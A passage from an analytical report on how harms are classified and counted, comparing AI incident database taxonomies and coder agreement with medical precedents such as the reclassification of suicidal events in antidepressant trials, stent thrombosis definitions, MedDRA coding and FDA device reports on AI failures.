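Searching by taxonomy code would avoid the variation in wording but cause other problems. MIT's subdomain for false or misleading information contains 105 incidents, and it covers AI systems that spread false information as well as those that generate it, so a program that recommends a misleading video could qualify. Recent cases can also lack codes, as the record for LNU v. Blanche does. A careful analyst would have to search by several words and by the relevant codes, then read the results.

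### How well coders agree

People using the same taxonomy can still code the same incident differently. According to *Lessons for Editors*, CSET reduced the variation between its annotators by refining definitions, examples and procedures, but could not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because it is often unclear whether the harm happened or only could have happened.

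Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, measured agreement on a taxonomy for AI security incidents. These involve an attack on an AI system, so Mata would be out of scope. After two of the researchers had tried the taxonomy on 16 incidents and the team had revised it, three of them used it to tag five more. They compared the tags with the *Jaccard index*:

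J = tags that both coders used / tags that at least one coder used

If two coders each assign six tags and have five in common, they use seven different tags between them and the index is 5/7, or 0.71. With four in common it is 4/8, or 0.50.

Agreement between the coders, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the five incidents, with a mean of 0.71. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Bieringer and colleagues call the overall agreement good, but five incidents are very few and the coders had helped to write the taxonomy, so outsiders might agree less. The Jaccard index also does not correct for chance, so the 0.71 is not comparable with a kappa of 0.71.

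When ChatGPT assigned the tags, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that language models should support human annotators and not replace them. The language model that Mengesha and colleagues used did better, agreeing with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But its task was easier, because it only had to decide whether an incident fitted a specific question. The two teams may also have used different models.

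The MIT labels are the most extensive use of automatic classification on AIID records. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* says the MIT project also scores the severity of harm, and a version of the scale on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds numerical criteria to CSET's levels. A program can apply the same instructions to every record and so avoid some of the variation between people. But if it tends to wrongly attribute the failure to the AI system when a lawyer relies on a chatbot, it will repeat that mistake across similar cases, and adding more incidents will not correct it. The AIID page about the MIT labels does not report how often they match human ones.

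Codes can also drift from their written definitions. In 2023, AIID's editors began tagging some reports as "responses," defined as official statements from the companies or people responsible for an AI system. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports with this tag and found that 97 percent did not meet the definition. Many instead described the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers. Two editors who both used this looser sense might have agreed on every tag, but an analyst who relied on the written definition would still have misread them.

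### The case for several taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can be useful because an incident's cause and the harm it does are separate questions. When court filings cite invented cases, the technical failure is much the same each time, but the consequences differ. Mata's lawyers paid a fine, the lawyers in Withers also had to leave the case, and a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a litigant who had no lawyer. Different failures can also lead to the same kind of harm. For example, an invented citation and a deepfake scam can both cause financial loss. A developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know the cause, while an insurer may care mainly about the loss.

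Sidhu and colleagues contrast taxonomies with definitions of an incident, which need reconciling because they determine what companies must legally report. There is no such pressure to reconcile taxonomies, and AIID has deliberately left room for reasonable people to classify an event differently.

This argument is convincing for taxonomies that separate cause from harm, but the MIT domains do not always do so. Sidhu and colleagues treat them as a taxonomy of harm, yet the largest subdomain, with 253 incidents, is "lack of capability or robustness", which sounds more like a cause. A chatbot that invents a court decision lacks a capability and also produces false information. Whichever subdomain the program assigns, the other's total will be too low for some purposes.

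Taxonomies are also more useful together when they cover the same incidents. To find out which technical failures lead to which harms, an analyst needs records that have both GMF and CSET codes. If the two teams had chosen their 188 and 214 incidents at random from 750, only about 54 would have both. The real overlap may well be larger, because annotators often start with older or better-known incidents, but those incidents would not be representative of the database.

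### Partial coverage and trends

Partial coverage makes trends hard to interpret, because a category can seem to grow or shrink when annotators choose different incidents. The most common known goal in the GMF data is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose. The two use different categories, but the age of the incidents probably matters too, since GMF annotators coded many of theirs before deepfake scams became common.

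Results can differ even within one taxonomy. On AIID's page for the MIT labels, 416 of 988 incidents (42 percent) are labeled intentional, compared with 51 percent in MIT's tracker. The tracker also has many more incidents of malicious use (426, compared with 283), so it seems to include more records, and the additional records appear to contain a larger share of deliberate harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share of intentional incidents rose every year. The number of capability failures may still have risen, because their share also depends on how many other incidents are recorded. If a database recorded 40 capability failures among 100 incidents in one year and 60 among 300 in the next, their share would fall from 40 to 20 percent even though their number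 rose by half. A surge in deepfake scams could produce this pattern, and systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of the reported incidents.

Some events are hard to date. *Lessons for Editors* gives the example of a Dutch scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children had gone into foster care. AIID treats the scandal as one incident, but an editor could also justify recording a separate incident for each family.

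Changes to the categories also make earlier and later counts harder to compare. MIT's domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains on the AIID page but 24 in the version that Sidhu and colleagues describe. They note that a taxonomy of AI technologies from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". Annotators can add new categories, but then they have to recode the old incidents or accept that the earlier and later counts measure different things. Recoding with a program takes much less work than having two annotators code each incident. To check whether a trend in the new codes is real, researchers would still need people to code a random sample from each year, including incidents the program had placed in other categories.

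## Drug and device trials whose harms were reclassified

Most of the relabelling experiments described earlier used a few AI models and one set of questions. Medicine has older and larger examples. Outside experts used a common definition to relabel harms that companies had recorded in many separate trials, and statisticians then compared the treatments again. One example concerns suicidal thoughts and acts among young people taking antidepressants, and the other concerns blood clots in coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open.

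### Suicidal events under other names

When a patient's health gets worse during a drug trial, the trial doctor describes the problem, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause. Coders at the drug company then match the description to a standard term, so that "felt sick" and "nausea" count as the same event. Most companies now take these terms from a shared dictionary, MedDRA, but in the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), used its own. Its coders filed most suicidal thoughts and acts in a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) under "emotional lability". HealthDay's *Antidepressant Paxil Isn't Safe for Teens, New Analysis Says* defines the term as a tendency to laugh or cry unexpectedly.

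Laughren (2004), in *Background Comments for February 2, 2004 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee*, describes how a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed suicidal events grouped with other kinds of events under "emotional lability". The FDA asked GSK to list the suicidal events separately. GSK's May 2003 report suggested that they were more common among young people on paroxetine than among those on a placebo. The FDA's earlier reviews of antidepressant trials in children had not raised this concern.

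In July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their own trials for 15 text strings, including "suic", "overdos", "hang" and "cut". Such a search returns many irrelevant records, because "cut" is part of "acute" and "gas" is part of "gastrointestinal". *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs* (Mosholder, 2004) reports that the maker of Prozac found 220 possible events, of which only 17 belonged in the analysis.

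The companies also interpreted the letter differently. Laughren reports that at least one company selected some of its cases knowing which patients had taken the drug. Another left out patients who may already have been suicidal before treatment began. Some classed nearly every event they found as a suicide attempt, while most dropped accidental injuries without reviewing them. One dropped case involved a child who "stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil while taking a test".

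Some of the confusion came from the FDA's own letter to the companies, which defined a suicide attempt as any self-injury, whether or not the patient wanted to die. FDA staff were questioning that definition by September. When Mosholder analysed the companies' replies, he gave more weight to events that met the usual regulatory criteria for "serious".

### The Columbia classification

The FDA then hired a group at Columbia University to reclassify the events. Laughren says the agency went outside because its staff were not experts on suicide and those who might have done the work had already seen many of the cases. Companies now had to account for the events they excluded and write a summary of each remaining case, including injuries and overdoses they considered accidental. Specialists from Columbia and other universities read the summaries without knowing which treatment the patient had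 received.

The Columbia Classification Algorithm for Suicide Assessment (C-CASA) has nine categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments*. These four matter most for the FDA's analysis:

| Category | Meaning | In the FDA's main count? |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | a potentially harmful act with at least some intent to die | yes |
| Preparatory act | steps towards such an act, stopped before any harm could begin | yes |
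| Suicidal ideation | thoughts of suicide | yes |
| Self-injury, intent unknown | the record does not show whether the patient wanted to die | no |

The classification therefore depends on the patient's intent, while the FDA had asked in its letter only whether the patient was injured. The boy with the pencil would probably fall in the last row unless his full record showed a motive.

Kelly Posner presented the Columbia group's work at an FDA advisory meeting in September 2004, where a team leader from another FDA office appraised the method. People who use C-CASA tend to agree with one another, and *Comparison of the Victorian emergency minimum dataset (VEMD) human intent coding descriptor*, a 2025 study of emergency patients in Australia, describes the system's inter-rater reliability as excellent. The Columbia experts agreed much less with the drug companies.

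### The risk before and after

Mosholder finished his analysis before the Columbia group had done its work. It covered 22 trials of nine drugs with 4,250 young patients. The companies had labelled 108 patients as having suicide-related events, 78 of them serious. Nobody died by suicide. Serious events affected 54 of the 2,298 patients on a drug (2.3 percent) and 24 of the 1,952 on a placebo (1.2 percent).

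Mosholder predicted that new labels would not remove this difference, because mislabelling usually weakens a real effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients on a drug and 10 of 1,000 on a placebo are truly suicidal, a ratio of 2. If coders mistakenly add 20 accidents to each group, the counts become 40 and 30 and the ratio falls to 1.33. Mislabelling would create a false difference only if it affected one group more than the other. Mosholder thought this unlikely, partly because he understood that the companies had labelled events without knowing the treatment. Laughren's memo, written a month earlier, shows that at least one company had sometimes labelled events knowing the treatment.

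In August 2004 Mosholder compared the companies' labels with the new ones. The last column of the table comes from subtracting the published figures.

| Companies' label | Columbia counted it | Columbia did not count it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related and serious | 61 | 17 |
| Suicide-related but not serious | 16 | 14 |
| Not on the companies' lists | 18 | |

The main count rose from 78 to 95. Reclassification added 34 events and removed 17. Thirteen of the 17 were removed because the patient's intent was unknown. Of the 112 events that appeared in either count, only 61 appeared in both, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.54.

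Tarek Hammad, an FDA reviewer, used the Columbia labels for a new meta-analysis. The ratios below compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo, so 1 means no difference. Every drug in the table except venlafaxine is an SSRI, a type of antidepressant.

| Trials | Companies' labels, serious events | Companies' labels, all events | Columbia labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1.89 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
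| SSRIs for depression | 1.87 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Citalopram | 2.54 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Sertraline | 2.52 | 1.72 | 1.48 |
| Paroxetine | 2.19 | 2.47 | 2.65 |
| Venlafaxine | 1.80 | 3.03 | 4.97 |
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Reclassifying the harms barely changed the overall result, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded 1 both before (1.18 to 3.04) and after (1.14 to 2.77). *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum* (Seligman and Trontell, 2004) called the two analyses very similar. The FDA later described the paediatric data, which Hammad and colleagues published in 2006, as the first systematic demonstration that antidepressants can cause suicidal thoughts or behavior, using the phrase "causal link" (FDA, 2006).

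The results for individual drugs changed much more. The four riskiest drugs in the first column are in reverse order in the last, with citalopram moving from first to fourth and venlafaxine from fourth to first. Neither order is reliable, because few patients had such events. The final interval for venlafaxine, for example, runs from 1.09 to 22.72.

This reversal came mainly from dropping the requirement that an event be serious, not from the Columbia experts' new labels. The middle column uses the companies' own labels and already has the drugs in the final order. Comparing the middle and last columns is a fairer test of the new labels, since both use Hammad's statistical method. Between those columns, the overall ratio falls only from 1.81 to 1.78, but the ratio for SSRIs in depression falls from 1.62 to 1.41 and is no longer statistically significant.

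Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the labels. The Columbia count drew on a wider search for cases. Hammad also stopped counting one day after treatment ended, while Mosholder had included the 30 days after treatment. It is unclear which period applies to the middle column.

Which patients are analysed together can matter as much as how harms are labelled. In the FDA's later analysis of antidepressant trials in adults, 248 of 39,729 patients on a drug had suicidal events (0.62 percent), compared with 196 of 27,164 on a placebo (0.72 percent). *The Revised Warning for Antidepressants and Suicidality* points out that the warning on the drugs would have stayed the same if the FDA had stopped at this combined result. The FDA then analysed age groups separately because of what it had found in children.

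### Study 329 counted again

Between 1994 and 1998, the trial Study 329 compared paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. Martin Keller and colleagues reported in 2001 that paroxetine was safe and effective. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the company's data and concluded that paroxetine was neither. The table gives three counts of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior.

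| Count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 points | 4.7 |
| The company's own report | 7 | 1 | 6.4 points | 6.5 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 2 | 9.5 points | 5.1 |

The reanalysis more than doubles the number of suicidal patients on paroxetine but hardly changes the ratio, because the placebo count also doubles. One of the two placebo patients was only a "possible" case. Without that patient, the ratio would be about 10.

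Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21 for the 2001 count and 0.02 for the reanalysis, so a reader relying on statistical significance alone would see a harm only in the reanalysis. Le Noury and colleagues chose not to test harms for significance. They criticise Keller and colleagues, and later GSK, for dismissing unfavourable data on harms because the differences were not significant.

New labels explain only part of the increase. The reanalysis also includes the weeks when patients tapered off their pills, which the company does not seem to have counted consistently. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine, and the company had placed that patient in the trial's next phase. Some events were also missing from the company's summary tables. For 31 patients on paroxetine, Le Noury and colleagues found 159 adverse events of all kinds in the original forms but only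 136 in the tables.

Grouping symptoms also hid a difference between paroxetine and placebo. Keller and colleagues put psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. Under that heading, paroxetine patients had 115 events and placebo patients had 65, making the per-patient rate 1.7 times as high on paroxetine. Without headaches and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, and the rate is 3.8 times as high, even with no events relabeled as suicidal.

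The recorded reasons for leaving the trial changed in a similar way. In the company's report, six paroxetine patients left during the main phase because of "intercurrent illness", meaning an illness that happened to occur during treatment, and none because of suicidality. In the reanalysis, none left because of intercurrent illness and five because of suicidality.

The new count is open to dispute. Le Noury and colleagues coded the events before adding the drug names, and a second person checked the codes, but they do not report how often the two agreed. They acknowledge that other researchers could classify some patients differently, three in particular, and reach other totals. They also disclose that David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK's documents for a case about Study 329. Coding without the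 drug names reduces the risk of bias in classifying events, but not in deciding which period to count.

GSK denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading. One reaction in Psychiatric News (2015) was that researchers can now handle adverse events better because methods have improved. That may be a fair defence of the original coders, but it does not make their count more accurate.

### Clots in coronary stents

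Early stents were bare metal, and the artery often narrowed again inside them, so manufacturers coated stents with drugs that largely prevent this. Doctors began to worry that the coated stents caused more *stent thrombosis*, a clot that blocks the stent, especially a year or more after the operation. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Stent thrombosis with drug eluting versus bare metal stents* describes these clots as rare but catastrophic, with death or a heart attack in up to 64.4 percent of cases.

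Stent trials often used the same name for outcomes they defined differently, another case of the jingle fallacy. *Clinical end points in coronary stent trials* (2007) says these differences had made results confusing to interpret. The Academic Research Consortium, an informal group of American and European research organisations, met in Washington and Dublin in 2006 to agree on common definitions. FDA staff and device manufacturers took part.

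The consortium graded clots by how certain the evidence is. *CYP2C19 Phenotype, Stent Thrombosis, Myocardial Infarction, and Mortality* summarises its categories, and the table compares them with the manufacturer Boston Scientific's older definition, given in *A prospective evaluation of the safety and efficacy of the TAXUS Element*.

| What happens to the patient | Boston Scientific | Consortium |
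|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of a blocked artery, and an X-ray of the artery shows a clot in the stent | confirmed | definite |
| A heart attack in the part of the heart that the stented artery supplies, but no X-ray | presumed | probable |
| An unexplained cardiac death 20 days after the operation | presumed | probable |
| An unexplained death two years after the operation | not counted | possible |

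These two definitions differ mainly on late deaths, where doctors suspected a problem with the coated stents. Leaving out late deaths could hide some fatal clots, but counting them all includes patients who died of something else, which could blur a real difference between stents in the way Mosholder described for antidepressants.

*Stent thrombosis in randomized clinical trials of drug-eluting stents* (2007) applied the consortium's categories to past trials. An independent committee judged all the events. The trials included 878 patients with stents coated in sirolimus, 1,400 with stents coated in paclitaxel and 2,267 with bare-metal stents. Over four years, clot rates did not differ significantly between coated and bare-metal stents.

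This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because clots are rare. If they affected 1 percent of patients with one stent and 2 percent with another, a comparison with 878 patients in each group would find a significant difference only about 40 percent of the time. A common definition made the trials comparable, but they still had too few patients to detect such a difference reliably. One percent of 878 is about nine people, so moving three or four deaths in or out of the count could change the rate by a third or more.

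NEJM Clinician describes a later analysis, from 2012, of 49 trials with 50,844 patients. Patients with a newer coated stent had significantly fewer definite clots after one year than those with any other stent studied, including bare-metal stents. That finding depended on a new product and a much larger sample as well as on a shared definition.

### Records, blinding and legal power

The harms could be reclassified only because the companies had kept records of individual cases as well as totals. The Columbia experts needed a written account of each case, and Le Noury and colleagues needed the forms that trial doctors had filled in. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* also credits these detailed forms for the new categories in Study 329. However, Le Noury and colleagues examined the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients. GSK supplied about 77,000 pages through a remote system that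 in practice only one person could use, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms the researchers checked.

Relabelling also cannot recover events that nobody recorded. Doctors in the antidepressant trials often asked patients only a general question such as "how have things been". Laughren considers this a poor way to learn about suicidal thoughts, which adolescents often conceal. The FDA responded in 2010 by recommending that psychiatric trials routinely use questionnaires whose answers fit the C-CASA categories.

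Reclassifying harms also required access to the records. The FDA already had reports on most of the antidepressant trials because American law gave companies extra time free of competition if they tested their drugs on children. It could write to all the manufacturers and, when their first answers were inconsistent, write again with stricter instructions. Le Noury and colleagues had no such power and had to negotiate with GSK for the forms.

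AI researchers who run benchmarks can store a model's complete output and recheck it under a new definition, whereas a doctor's note is already a summary. Entries in incident databases rely mostly on news articles, which may leave out the detail that a later definition depends on, just as the drug companies' files often did not show whether a patient had wanted to die.

### Choices that a common definition leaves open

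Researchers who adopt the same classification still have to decide which of its categories to count. The study of emergency patients in Australia used C-CASA but tested two definitions of a suicide attempt, one that included preparatory acts and one that didn't. In stent research, *CYP2C19 Phenotype* combines definite, probable and possible clots, while the comparison of 49 trials reports only definite clots. Both rates follow the consortium's definitions, but comparing them directly would be misleading.

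*Identifying stent thrombosis*, by Vranckx, Kint and colleagues, also questioned the definitions themselves in a critical appraisal of the consortium's categories. Donald Cutlip, a co-author, had helped to write those categories. They remain in use. *Stent Thrombosis*, a review from March 2026, separates definite clots, confirmed by X-ray or tissue evidence, from probable and possible ones.

Common definitions have not fixed the gaps in the older literature on antidepressants either. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) still found that adolescent trials reported safety incompletely. They limited their main comparison to efficacy results they could trace to a source.

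## MedDRA, the shared dictionary for adverse events

The experts who reclassified antidepressant and stent harms each dealt with one kind of event, after the trials had ended. For everyday reporting, drug companies and regulators use a single dictionary for every kind of harm, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). It is probably the closest existing model for a common vocabulary of AI failures. Some AI failures already enter a similar reporting system for medical devices.

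### Why one dictionary replaced several

Before MedDRA, companies could use several dictionaries. The FDA had COSTART for reports about drugs already on sale, the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre maintained WHO-ART, and Japan had its own list. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012) note in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* that companies also often altered a dictionary to suit a particular trial. Two companies could therefore report the same reaction in different terms, and a company that sold a drug in several countries might have to code the same case more than once.

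The drug industry and regulators began developing MedDRA together in 1994, at first so that companies could submit reports electronically in a standard form. The first version came out in 1999. By 2012 companies had to use it when they applied to sell a drug in the European Union or Japan, and American regulators preferred it.

MedDRA matched doctors' descriptions more closely than the older COSTART dictionary. In a 1997 comparison that Schroll and colleagues review, Brown and colleagues coded the adverse events from one drug trial in both dictionaries. They found an exact or acceptable term for 90 percent of the events in MedDRA and 62 percent in COSTART. They used 267 different MedDRA codes and 169 COSTART codes, and the list of the ten most common adverse events differed substantially between the two. Because the underlying events were the same, the drug's apparent side effects depended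 partly on the dictionary.

### One complaint at five levels

Suppose the woman in the clinic note really does develop a cough, and her doctor reports "dry, tickly cough since starting lisinopril". A coder would enter it like this:

| Level | What it contains | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | synonyms and variant wordings | Dry cough |
| Preferred term | a single medical concept | Cough |
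| High level term | a group of related concepts | Coughing and associated symptoms |
| High level group term | a broader group | Respiratory disorders NEC (not elsewhere classified) |
| System organ class | a body system, cause or purpose | Respiratory, thoracic and mediastinal disorders |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the other four entries follow automatically. *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports 81,812 lowest level terms and 24,289 preferred terms, or about three wordings for each concept. The top level has 27 organ classes. A preferred term can belong to several of them, but one is its primary class, so that each event appears only once in a summary table.

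MedDRA leaves out drug names, devices, and words for severity or frequency, among other things (Sharma, 2021, *Introduction to MedDRA*). A slight cough and one that keeps the patient awake all night therefore get the same code, so companies have to record severity separately.

Coders also follow a manual that prohibits inferring a diagnosis from symptoms. If a report reads "cut her own wrist", they should enter a self-inflicted laceration, not a suicide attempt, unless the report clearly gives suicide as the purpose. The Columbia experts likewise had a separate category for self-injury with unknown intent. Schroll and colleagues object that the manual's rule makes suicide attempts much harder to find in drug trials.

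They also point out that MedDRA has no formal definitions of adverse events. If one doctor diagnoses high blood pressure at 130/80 and another at 140/90, both diagnoses get the same code. MedDRA therefore standardises the names of harms but not the case definitions, so its users can still commit the jingle fallacy.

### How often coders agree

Schroll and colleagues looked for research on how consistently people code adverse events. They found 520 publications and included 12, only one of which compared coders with each other. In that study, Toneatti and colleagues had two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently code 260 events from a clinical trial. The coders chose different preferred terms for 32 events (12 percent). They differed on only about 5 percent at higher levels of the hierarchy, so many of the disagreements were between related terms.

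With thousands of terms to choose from, two coders would rarely agree by chance, so kappa was probably a little below 0.88. That is well above the 0.56 and 0.68 for people who judged entries in the AI Incident Database. But the MedDRA coders had an easier task, because a doctor had already decided what happened and written it down. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Toneatti and colleagues extended the study to 1,640 events, a medical committee judged about 10 percent of the codes inaccurate.

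The study's coders were using MedDRA for the first time, in a version from the early 2000s. Agreement today could be higher because coders have more practice, or lower because they have more terms to choose from.

Decisions outside the dictionary can change a count far more than coders' choices do. Drug trials usually report only events that start or worsen after treatment begins. Suppose a patient mentions a "headache" before taking the drug and "head pain" afterwards. An analyst who compares the exact words counts a new event, while one who compares preferred terms probably does not. Nilsson and Koke, whose 2001 study is among the 12, identified at least 26 ways of applying the rule, which gave from two to seven events on the same test data.

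### One reaction under three terms

A more precise dictionary also spreads similar cases over more terms. Brown found that 315 WHO-ART terms corresponded to 943 MedDRA preferred terms, about three for each. This spread can hide a side effect when regulators search their databases for *signals*, which are signs that a drug may cause a reaction nobody had linked to it.

One common measure is the *reporting odds ratio*:

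ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the reaction and *b* is the number that don't. For all other drugs, *c* and *d* are the same two numbers. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

The ratio compares reports with other reports, because the database has no record of people who took the drug without problems. It is used to choose what to investigate and does not measure a patient's risk.

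In an invented database of 100,000 reports, 1,000 concern one drug. Twelve of those mention a liver problem, but coders have used three different terms for it. No report contains more than one of the terms.

| Term | This drug (1,000 reports) | Other drugs (99,000 reports) | ROR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver function test abnormal | 5 | 250 | 1.98 | 0.82 to 4.82 |
| Hepatic function abnormal | 4 | 200 | 1.98 | 0.74 to 5.35 |
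| Hepatic enzyme increased | 3 | 150 | 1.98 | 0.63 to 6.23 |
| All three together | 12 | 600 | 1.99 | 1.12 to 3.54 |

The ratio is about 2 in every row. An analyst who flags a drug only when the whole interval is above 1 would miss the problem under each separate term but catch it when the terms are combined. Grouping the cases by organ class would not reliably bring them together. Schroll and colleagues note that abnormal liver function tests belong to "Investigations" and abnormal hepatic function to "Hepatobiliary disorders".

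*Standardised MedDRA queries* address this. Each is a ready-made list of preferred terms, from any organ class, that may indicate the same condition. Many have a narrow version, limited to terms that almost certainly indicate the condition, and a broad version that adds less specific terms.

Adding vague terms can also hide a signal. Suppose an analyst adds fatigue to the three liver terms, and fatigue appears in 40 reports on the drug and 4,000 on other drugs, about 4 percent of the reports in each group. The ratio falls to 1.13, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.49, and the signal disappears again. Splitting the liver reports creates a jangle problem, and combining them with fatigue creates a jingle problem. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to decide which terms belong together.

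There is little evidence on how often any of this happens in practice. The studies in the review counted terms or coded the same reports twice. They show that splitting could hide a harm, but they did not count harms that analysts had missed. The review's evidence that companies seldom group terms comes from a survey that only 12 of 29 invited MedDRA users answered. The review makes a stronger case against one official recommendation, which allowed analysts to choose their groupings after seeing the data, so they could pick the grouping that made a drug look safest.

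### New versions and old totals

A new version of MedDRA comes out every six months, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, last updated March 2026). The Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO) handles the revisions. Companies can request new terms but can't add them themselves. The version 25.1 release notes (MedDRA, 2022) summarise the changes in each organ class, and users can look up every change request the MSSO has considered since version 5.1.

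These changes can create false trends. Suppose a company receives 200 reports a year under one preferred term, and a new version moves a wording that accounts for 60 of them to a different term. The count under the original term drops to 140, although just as many patients had the reaction. Toneatti and colleagues checked 436 lowest level terms from a trial coded in version 5.0 and found that 38 (9 percent) had a different preferred term, organ class, or both in version 6.1.

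An analyst can remove this kind of break by applying the current version to all the old reports, because the original wording still has a place in the hierarchy. This works less well when a new version splits a general term into specific ones, because somebody then has to reread the old reports, and some will lack the necessary detail. The Danish agency also wants everyone in the reporting network to agree on a date for switching versions, since reports sent during the changeover could otherwise follow two hierarchies.

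### AI failures in medical device reports

Because MedDRA does not cover devices, reports about faulty pacemakers, scanners and diagnostic software use other codes. In the United States, these reports go into the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). Under the rules described in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties too. The same rules apply to the 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

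In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and scheduled MAUDE to move into it that May. According to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the launch did not change what companies have to submit.

The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members are national regulators. According to FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, each FDA code corresponds to exactly one IMDRF code, and companies that want a new code must now request it from the forum. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reports that every member except China and Russia has fully adopted the terminology.

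In an example from IMDRF (2026), a guide published in February, an AI program that checks chest X-rays misses pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The manufacturer discovers that the program's training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The last column below comes from FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*.

| Group of codes | Codes in the example | Who must supply them |
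|---|---|---|
| Device problem | False Negative Result | manufacturers, importers, hospitals |
| Component | Computer Software | manufacturers, importers, hospitals |
| Signs and symptoms | Pneumonia | manufacturers, importers, hospitals |
| Health impact | five codes, including Delay to Diagnosis | manufacturers, importers, hospitals |
| Type of investigation | log review; analysis of information from the hospital | manufacturers |
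| Investigation findings | Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified | manufacturers |
| Investigation conclusion | Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process | manufacturers |

Only the last two rows mention AI. A blood test that missed an infection could get the same device problem code as the X-ray program. If the hospital reported the case itself, its codes would not show that AI was involved. The manufacturer's codes would not show it either if the manufacturer never found the cause. A count of the AI codes therefore includes only failures that a company has investigated and traced to its training or validation process.

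A search by category could miss the case too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts MAUDE reports into the 27 top-level problem categories. Category A11 covers software, including AI systems, but "False Negative Result" belongs to A09. An analyst who treated A11 as the category for AI failures would leave out the missed pneumonia unless someone had also given the report an A11 code.

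The device codes classify what went wrong with the output without using AI researchers' names for it. If regulators treated the clinic summary program as a medical device, the doubled dose and the invented trial might both go under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". This would avoid arguments about whether either was a hallucination, but the shared code would not distinguish contradicting a source from making one up.

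Unlike MedDRA, the device terminology comes with definitions, and IMDRF tells coders to read the full definition before choosing a term. If nothing fits, they can enter "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available", and the guide suggests requesting a new code if they do so regularly. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026) reports that the forum received 380 change requests for the latest revision and accepted 128. *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) describes the previous year's changes, in which the forum added 36 terms, changed 56 and retired eight.

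The latest revision also includes a *crosswalk*, a table that maps the device problem codes to MedDRA terms. It covers only the top two of the three levels of device codes. False negatives and false positives have separate codes on the third level, under the same parent. Converting reports with this table alone would lose the difference between a program that misses pneumonia and one that reports it in healthy lungs.

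### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489, concerning 36 of the 691 devices it examined. The totals differ partly because researchers have to compile their own lists of AI devices and then search for each device by name or approval number.

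Most of the 943 reports concern a few products. The product codes for a system that identifies microbes and for a home blood glucose monitor account for 594 of them, or 63 percent. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four largest product codes add up to 82 percent. Either way, the reports reveal little about most AI devices. They also don't show that the most-reported products are especially bad, since nobody knows how often people use each device, and some manufacturers may report more diligently than others.

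None of the 943 reports includes the location of the event, which matters for AI devices because a program that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. The date is missing from 32 percent of reports, compared with 22 percent for medical devices in general. Whether the reporter was a health professional is missing from 73 percent according to the text, or 65 percent when calculated from the printed counts, compared with 43 percent for all devices.

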